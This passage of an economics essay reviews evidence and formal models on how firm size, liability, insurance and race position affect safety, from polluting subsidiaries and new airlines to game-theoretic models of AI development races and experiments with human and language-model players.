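A large company can also protect itself without an outside contractor by owning the dangerous plant through a subsidiary, a separate legal company whose debts the parent normally does not have to pay. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether this protection affects safety. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's polluted site only if it ran the site itself. Courts in some regions had previously held parents liable for having the power to control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrow test. The ruling therefore reduced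 parents' liability in those regions and left it much the same elsewhere.

Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. They also compared plants with the same parent, which removes differences between companies' managers. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the regions where parents gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. These plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer production changes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution does not seem to have come from increased production.

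The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the judgment-proof argument predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. It was also larger where the parent was publicly traded. These parents were often large, established companies, but they cut back on safety at plants whose clean-up bills they no longer expected to pay. So a company's total wealth can be a poor guide to how much it stands to lose on a particular project. This may also apply to driverless cars, which Uber and General Motors both developed through separate units.

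Selling a dangerous asset is simpler still. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than wells that had not, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that large firms had sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms kept. Not all such sales are attempts to avoid the cost of plugging, which is typically $20,000 to $180,000. Small firms often have lower running costs and can profit from wells that a large firm would shut, and the wells that change owners tend to be poor ones already.

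### Were new airlines more dangerous?

New airlines seem a more direct test, because they involve a firm's age as well as its finances. Until 1978 the US government decided which airlines could fly which routes. Deregulation then let new carriers compete with companies that had been flying for decades, and two studies published in 1989 had conflicting findings on what happened to safety.

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, in *Airline Safety*, measured a passenger's risk of death on a randomly chosen flight and found it considerably higher on the new jet carriers than on the established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, in *New Entrants and Safety*, used a wider set of safety indicators and found no significant difference between the two groups.

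The disagreement is easier to understand given how rarely airliners crash. Suppose that new and old airlines are equally safe, averaging one fatal crash per million flights, and that the new airlines together make a million flights. The new airlines would have about a 37 per cent chance of no fatal crash, which would make them look perfect, and about a 26 per cent chance of two or more, which would make them look at least twice as dangerous as they are. Indicators such as maintenance spending are less sensitive to luck, but they measure safety less directly, since an airline can spend heavily on maintenance and still do it badly.

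A young airline may have a poor safety record because it has few assets, and so weak incentives to take care, or because it doesn't know how to fly safely in unfamiliar conditions. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet took off from Washington in a snowstorm with ice on its wings, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Air Florida had flown only within its home state until shortly before deregulation, and investigators named the crew's limited experience of flying jets in winter as a contributing cause. The pilots' own lives were at stake, so greater liability for their employer would hardly have given them a stronger reason to take care.

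People often cite ValuJet, a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993, as a startup that cut corners. In May 1996 one of its aircraft caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started in a cargo hold carrying oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had not packed or labelled properly. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the contractor, ValuJet for failing to supervise it, and the Federal Aviation Administration for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold.

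The judgment-proof argument does not explain this very well, because ValuJet was profitable and growing quickly and so had a lot to lose. Its managers may have underestimated the danger of relying on contractors while the company grew so fast. After the crash, the regulator grounded the airline for more than three months, and in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran. The name change also shows why reputation can be a weak deterrent, since the company could drop a brand that passengers no longer trusted and keep its aircraft.

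Finances probably did affect safety elsewhere in the industry. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly among the smaller carriers. Most of these airlines had been in business for many years, so being new cannot explain the pattern. Low profits may lead an airline to spend less on safety, but bad management could also cause both the low profits and the accidents.

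Researchers have more crashes to study in trucking. The government opened that industry to new firms in 1980, and Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found in a 1989 study that new carriers had more accidents than established ones. American regulators now monitor each new interstate carrier for 18 months and audit its safety management. The policy treats the problem largely as inexperience, since an early audit can teach a new owner which records to keep and which rules apply to drivers.

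Weak incentives explain less in trucking because of the insurance rules. From the mid-1980s, federal law required most interstate carriers of ordinary freight to have at least $750,000 of liability cover, whatever their age, so even a new carrier with almost no assets was insured for the full cost of most crashes. But a serious crash can cost far more than that, and an insurer may know little about a new company, so the rule reduced the difference in incentives without removing it.

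Inexperience and weak incentives have different remedies and should show up differently in the data. If inexperience is to blame for a firm's poor record, the record should improve with practice, even if the firm's finances stay the same. If the cause is weak incentives, it should improve when the firm becomes liable for more of the harm, even if the firm has learnt nothing. The Texas and *Bestfoods* results fit the incentive explanation, since behaviour changed in both cases after the law did. The record of new carriers fits inexperience at least as well as it fits weak incentives.

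Established airlines had spent decades flying the same kinds of aircraft as the newcomers, but incumbents in a technology race may not have a similar advantage in experience. When a technology is new to everybody, an incumbent may know more about testing and regulators without knowing more about how the product fails.

### When the harm is larger than any firm

Large companies can also be judgment-proof. Shavell noted in 1986 that liability for harmful drugs, oil spills or radioactive leaks could exceed the assets of even a large enterprise. Akey and Appel give three cases involving polluted land. The EPA made claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

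Suppose a much worse accident would do $10 trillion of harm, and a precaution would again cut its chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents an expected $100 billion of harm. A company worth $1 trillion counts only its own possible loss, so the precaution saves it an expected $10 billion. A startup worth $1 billion saves an expected $10 million. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the larger company takes it and the startup does not. If it costs $50 billion, neither takes it, even though it would prevent twice that much expected harm.

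Wealth still matters in this example when safety has a fixed price, but a delay usually costs a large firm more than a small one. Suppose postponing the product for a year would cut the risk by the same amount and cost each firm 2 per cent of its value. The giant would give up $20 billion to save $10 billion, and the startup would give up $20 million to save $10 million. Neither would wait, so the giant's extra wealth would make no difference.

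If the possible harm exceeds what either firm owns, the wealthier firm has a stronger reason to delay only if delaying costs it a smaller share of its value. As with the portfolio effect, this is most likely for a company with many other products.

A firm's debts matter as well as its size. In the *Bestfoods* study, the rise in pollution came mainly from plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A company in that position may have little more to lose from another accident, and it needs cash soon. Even a healthy firm may have fewer assets at risk than its accounts suggest. *Death of Liability* describes how a firm can do risky business while placing its wealth where courts can't reach it, and compares the legal system to a poker game in which players can win while keeping their chips out of the pot.

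### Can insurance remove the difference?

Compulsory insurance could in principle give a poor firm the same incentives as a rich one. In the example of the $1 billion accident, the law could require the firm with $50 million in assets to insure for the full amount. If insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out, the premium would be $20 million without the safety work and $10 million with it. Spending $5 million on the safety work would then save the firm $10 million, as it does for the rich firm. The safety work and premium together would cost $15 million, so the firm would no longer launch the product worth $8 million.

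Requiring insurance makes a firm more careful only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can't, it must charge the same premium whether or not the firm does the safety work, so a fully insured firm gains nothing from doing it. The requirement could then make a careful firm careless. A firm with $600 million in assets would have done the work to protect its own money, but it loses that reason once the law makes it insure the whole $1 billion.

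The government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take part. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this can be better than insurance when insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes, because a firm that meets the minimum still has its own money at risk. But the rule also excludes poor firms whose products would do more good than harm, which is why Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. In a technology race, a high minimum would also keep out startups whose arrival might push an incumbent to hurry.

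The Texas bonds show that such rules can narrow the gap between firms, partly because insurers could look up a driller's past record. But they did not end the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 wells in the state had no established owner, and Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reported a record backlog of more than 11,000. These totals include wells drilled long ago, so they do not contradict Boomhower's finding that departing firms abandoned fewer wells after the rule. Still, a bond protects the public only up to its face value, and an owner can postpone the plugging bill by keeping a nearly empty well in production. New Texas rules on plugging inactive wells take effect in September 2027.

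Insurers are also least willing to cover risks where the difference between rich and poor firms matters most. When the United States made polluters liable for cleaning up toxic sites in 1980, many people expected insurers to police the chemical industry by charging careless firms more. By 1983 at least a dozen companies sold pollution cover, and more than 40 had joined a pool to share the risk. The market collapsed the following year, when London firms that insured the insurers withdrew. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* counts about eight pollution insurers left worldwide, most of which covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners. Only two would insure chemical plants and similarly heavy risks. Firms racing to build a new technology are likely to have the same difficulty getting cover, because insurers have no accident record to base prices on.

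## Who cuts safety in models of a race, the leader or the follower?

A firm's assets affect how much it would lose in an accident, and its place in the race affects how much it could gain by risking one. In the simplest of several formal models built by economists and AI researchers, the follower is willing to accept more danger than the leader, which forces the leader to cut safety too. In models where firms can wait and watch each other, a follower may take more risks or hold back, and a leader may pause while the follower catches up.

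### How a follower's threat lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

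A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by going just below *s* − *D*. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It stays behind only if

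*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. This matches the paper's result for the leader. The paper gives no figure for the follower, but one follows from the scores. The follower's score must equal the leader's, because otherwise the leader could take more care and still win. The follower's safety is therefore lower by exactly *D*. (Once the leader reaches complete safety, the follower can be anywhere up to *D* below it.)

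With enmity at 0.5, the results are:

| Lead *D* | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 or more | 0% |

In the second row, the follower would get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

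The follower plans the less safe product but never wins, so all the danger comes from the leader, which takes less care than it would like because the follower is close behind. The risk falls as the lead grows and rises with enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity at 1, the risk goes back up to 60 per cent.

More competitors usually make things worse, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The paper's formulas give these average risks when enmity is 0.5:

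| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the risk in their model is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

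The model's main weakness is that each firm decides only once, so it cannot respond to its rival, wait to learn more, or slow down on condition that its rival does the same.

### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which rivals can wait before launching a technology. The paper, a preliminary draft, is about states racing for military uses of AI, but little in the mathematics is specific to states. The model has three levels of knowledge, and in every period each side has some chance of moving up one. Each side can launch the most advanced version it knows how to build, launch a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. The most advanced version carries the greatest risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A side that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can launch it safely.

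Waiting therefore makes a later launch safer. It also gives the follower time to catch up or overtake, but the leader may finish first.

In a simplified version of the race, the follower is sure to lose if it waits. Its payoff is 0 if it wins, the negative of its enmity if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster. Suppose that launching now has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of failing harmlessly, after which the follower loses anyway.

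- If enmity is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and launching is worth −0.2 − (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.5. The follower gambles.
- If enmity is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and launching is worth −0.2 − (0.5 × 0.3) = −0.35. The follower waits.
- If enmity is 0.6 but the launch has only a 5 per cent chance of winning and a 75 per cent chance of failing harmlessly, launching is worth −0.65. The follower waits.

A follower gambles when it would hate to lose and its cruder technology has a fair chance of winning. In the full model, the chance of catching up gives the follower another reason to wait, but Stafford and his co-authors find that its decision still depends on enmity and on how well the cruder technology works.

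This partly reverses the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a close race is always more dangerous. When the follower is desperate and capable, the risk falls if it catches up, because it then knows enough to compete with a version of the technology it understands. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises if it catches up.

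A leader that would prefer to wait may also hurry if the follower is about to gamble, because launching first and winning would end the race before the follower can cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns when a disaster hurt mainly the side that caused it. That case is closer to a drug or a driverless car than to a catastrophe affecting the whole industry.

Safer technology can make both sides less careful. In one numerical example with low enmity, neither side launched its most advanced version if the risk of disaster from doing so was above about 20 per cent, and both always launched it if the risk was below about 17 per cent. A safety improvement that cut the risk of a launch from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements reduce the overall danger, since both sides are already launching by then.

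### When the leader pauses

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made. The safety threshold, which is the most advanced capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

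There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, the two firms share a hazard, a continuing chance of a disaster that would end all profits for both. This hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so the follower doesn't add to it, however fast it moves, until it takes the lead.

That is why the two firms behave differently in what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile. The follower always races. The leader may race to a certain distance above the threshold, but then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. Once both firms are level and on the threshold, they move forward together at speed *g*, with no risk of disaster.

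The leader gives up its advantage by slowing down, so it needs a good reason to do it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. A firm that slows alone from full speed to the speed of the threshold loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, each firm loses only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the other's progress hurts it less.

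In both cases, the benefit is avoiding the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as unattractive as it is under the real hazard, which may rise. Comparing the effective hazard with the two costs gives three cases. The middle column uses one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
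|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

An outcome is stable here if neither firm could do better by changing its behaviour alone. When the danger is low, a firm does better by racing even if its rival would have slowed with it, but when the danger is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

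In the middle case, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh work through an effective hazard of 0.9, with the leader on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. The leader's expected profit, per unit of what it currently earns, is 0.3448 if it races at once. If it slows to the speed of the threshold and the follower catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396. If the follower catches up and then paces with it, the same formulas give about 0.370. Compared with racing at once, slowing therefore raises the leader's expected profit by roughly 7 per cent if the follower will cooperate and lowers it by about 1.5 per cent if not.

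Pacing does not always happen, even where it is stable. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing indefinitely, because waiting for the threshold would take too long and the existing technology would remain dangerous in the meantime. If the threshold is somewhat closer, the leader may race briefly before pausing, which takes it further above the threshold without extending its lead over the follower.

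Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard were 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing would no longer be stable. Patience also helps sustain pacing when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later part of a race.

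These results are the strongest theoretical support for expecting leaders to show restraint, and Anthropic has made one of its commitments to slow down conditional on having a lead. But the model has only two firms, and each can see exactly what the other is doing.

### Why hidden progress makes pausing harder

AI developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Before deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger. The delay lets a firm pretend to pace itself while racing in secret, and by the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

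If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms never pace together, and if it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace together however long the delay. Between the cutoffs, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. With the values from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, the delay can be at most about 0.61 units of the model's time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09, so disclosure must be much faster when the technology is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, track their internal progress.

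This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in that model can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival start racing can race too, and the prospect of that response discourages both from starting.

Transparency has a drawback even when firms can react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two equal firms that can stop for good but cannot restart. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, each would prefer to stop second. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, the temptation to wait can keep both from stopping at once, as they otherwise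 would have.

If news arrives slowly enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. In the paper's numerical example, the delay has to be about 15 times the average time until a disaster, so distrust is probably the more realistic worry. In the earlier model, a leader can risk pausing partly because it can always start again. If pausing meant losing its staff or investors for good, it would have much more reason to wait for the other firm to pause first.

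### More firms and more money

Two firms may manage to hold back in a race where five would not. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, human-like abilities. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

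They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

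Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra money makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than this, because they spend enough of it on safety, and more dangerous when there are more, because they spend too much of it on speed. A firm's wealth is therefore not a reliable sign that it will be cautious.

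*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* illustrates how large the effect of numbers could be. It models equally strong AI labs during a period of very rapid progress, and assumes that three labs racing at full speed would face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a scenario and is not an estimate, so the comparisons matter more than the levels:

| Number of labs | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
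|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

These figures assume that adding labs would not change the industry's total danger if each lab kept its research share constant. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join. Even so, total risk rose with each added lab in the cases the paper calculated, from one lab to five.

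In the same model, a single firm reduces the risk much less by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three followed the same rule, so one lab's restraint achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would. Labs in this model choose one research share and keep to it, so a rival cannot catch up first and then agree to pace, as the follower does in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether rivals can respond in that way.

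Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic that a credible commitment by one firm would slow the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, when one firm slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab would keep if it lost, but speed up if the prize is relatively small.

Even a catastrophic danger may not slow firms down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, finds that constant racing is unstable when the danger is high enough. Different assumptions about the prize probably explain much of the disagreement. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the winner takes almost everything, so a firm that comes second has little left to lose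 in a disaster. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms go on earning profits, which gives each a reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that well-designed liability could deter an unsafe launch, since a leader that doesn't know the odds of a disaster can't confidently dismiss the risk.

### Where incumbents and startups fit

These models rank firms by their position in the race, and most assume the firms are otherwise identical. None includes an incumbent or a startup, so applying them to established firms first requires knowing whether the incumbent is ahead.

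An incumbent is likely to lead when the new technology builds on something the firm already has, such as patents, data or specialised staff, or when the firm moved early to keep a rival out. It also leads if it won the previous round of the same race, as OpenAI and Anthropic had by 2026. It is more likely to follow when it holds back because the new product threatens its old one, as many disk-drive makers did and as Google may have done with its chatbot.

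An incumbent that waits, whether for safety or to protect its profits, may let a startup take the lead. It is then a follower with a great deal to lose, and Stafford and colleagues predict that such a follower will gamble if it is capable. The same company could therefore look careful at first and reckless later, even if its management and values stayed the same.

A firm's existing business can still affect the payoffs in these models, though not always in the expected way. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's, so how safe the leader is depends on how badly the follower wants to win.

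In the earlier example of a new product, the incumbent earned 150 if it launched first and 40 if the startup did, while the startup earned 60 if it launched first and nothing otherwise. If a disaster would leave either firm with nothing, the incumbent's enmity is (150 − 40)/150, or about 0.73, and the startup's is 1. With a lead of 0.4 over the startup, the incumbent can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, for a disaster risk of 60 per cent. With the same lead over the incumbent, the startup can maintain about 0.55, for a risk of 45 per cent. The startup is the safer leader here because the incumbent would still earn 40 if the startup launched first without a disaster.

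That result depends on the incumbent keeping some profit when it loses the race. If the new product would wipe out its old business completely, its enmity is also 1 and the difference disappears. Its enmity also rises if the old business would survive a disaster, because the incumbent then has less to lose from one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard* comes closer to the usual argument that firms with more to lose take more care. Each lab has some value that it keeps if it loses the race but that a catastrophe would destroy. In the main case, where the prize is worth three times that value, labs put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If the prize is worth only as much as that value, the figures fall to about 8 per cent and 49 per cent. A race among firms with large businesses outside it should therefore be slower. But all the labs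 in the model are alike, so it cannot show how such a firm would behave against a startup that would have nothing left if it lost.

Startups may also be less patient than established firms. A startup that must raise money within a year has to care more about the near future than a company with steady profits does, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* less patient firms are more inclined to race. But Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms are equally patient, so the idea that startups would be more inclined to race is a plausible extension of their model, not one of its results.

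The models also assume that managers judge the odds correctly and care only about expected payoffs. A founder may worry about a disaster more than its effect on the firm's profits would justify, and the managers of a firm that has fallen behind may take risks that lower its expected payoff. Experiments can test whether people who are behind do take such risks.

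## Do people and firms take more risk when they fall behind?

Formal models disagree about whether a follower takes more risk or holds back, and little evidence addresses the question directly. Firms that are behind seem to work harder to catch up. It is less clear that being behind makes people or firms careless, even in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which Boeing rushed to develop to match its rival Airbus and two of which crashed.

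### A race for a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. Each round also paid a few points, always more for Unsafe than for Safe.

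At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The loser faced no such risk. Each Unsafe move the winner had made raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

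These rules make a small amount of danger very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player's expected earnings in points would be:

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
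| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player who chooses Unsafe just once breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, so the move is worthwhile even at the highest risk. If the rival responds by choosing Unsafe too and both continue, they end up much worse off than if both had stayed Safe, except in the 10 per cent group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict their behaviour in the race.

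The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Comparisons with the other two groups are less reliable because 69 per cent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other background characteristics.

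### What being behind did to the players

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They chose these exploratory tests after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely.

They found that position mattered when both players had just chosen Safe. The further behind a player was, the more likely that player was to switch to Unsafe. The estimated effect was −0.238 for each step of lead, with a p-value of 0.113, so a result at least this strong would turn up about 11 per cent of the time if position made no difference. When the analysis also accounted for each player's first-round choice, the effect was −0.296 and the p-value was 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With an effect of that size, falling one step further behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 57 per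 cent.

The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A single estimate of the effect of position across all situations was close to zero. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

The rival's last move had a stronger and more reliable effect. Its coefficient was 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) after controlling for first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level, seeing the rival choose Unsafe would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 per cent. If firms behave similarly, a leader that visibly takes risks with safety could lead its follower to take more risk even when the gap between them is small.

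Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers did. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that followers take the risks, because players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe. Since a player's position depends partly on earlier risk-taking and was not randomly assigned, the data cannot show that falling behind caused anyone to choose Unsafe.

The game's rules also give losing players a reason to be reckless that many real firms lack. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for Unsafe at no risk. A real firm that is behind still has to pay for its accidents, unless it has too few assets to cover the damages.

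The money at stake in the experiment was a few pounds, and a setback hurt nobody except the player. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), by Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero, uses data on professional weightlifters, who have more to gain and must announce the weight they will attempt. Lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those further down the ranking were more cautious. This somewhat supports the idea that a follower gambles when it has a fair chance of winning, although a weightlifter who fails mostly harms his own result.

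### The same race played by language models

In a follow-up from August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the models differed widely:

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
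| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Being behind also affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal happened because companies that had already made many Unsafe moves were more likely to be in the lead. Position hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 87 per cent of the time when last and 84 per cent when leading.

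The description of the executive mattered far more than position in the race. Moving from the most cautious to the most risk-loving description raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is uncertain how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices could also change when they described the same game in different words.

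The follow-up reveals little about how a company's board would behave, because a language model has no shareholders and no job to lose, and the game leaves out regulation and harm to the public. The results do show that the rules alone don't make every player who is behind take more risk. The large effect of the prompt's description of the executive is consistent with the idea that a firm's leaders can matter more than its place in the race, though an instruction in a prompt is a poor substitute for a company's culture.

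### Do followers innovate more?

There is better evidence about real firms' speed than about their safety. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the disk-drive industry, in which the firm with the highest storage density could take many customers from its competitors. He found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, as Reinganum's model of patent races predicts. This held when he controlled for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many new firms were entering, probably because firms in those conditions have less reason to watch one particular rival.

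*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004) as further evidence that firms that are behind try to catch up. But among disk-drive makers, those close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those far behind were more likely to leave the industry.

The gap Lerner found between leaders and followers could arise because followers hurry or because leaders slow down. Igami found that fear of losing existing sales explained much of why established disk-drive makers delayed, and a technological leader may have more of those sales to protect.

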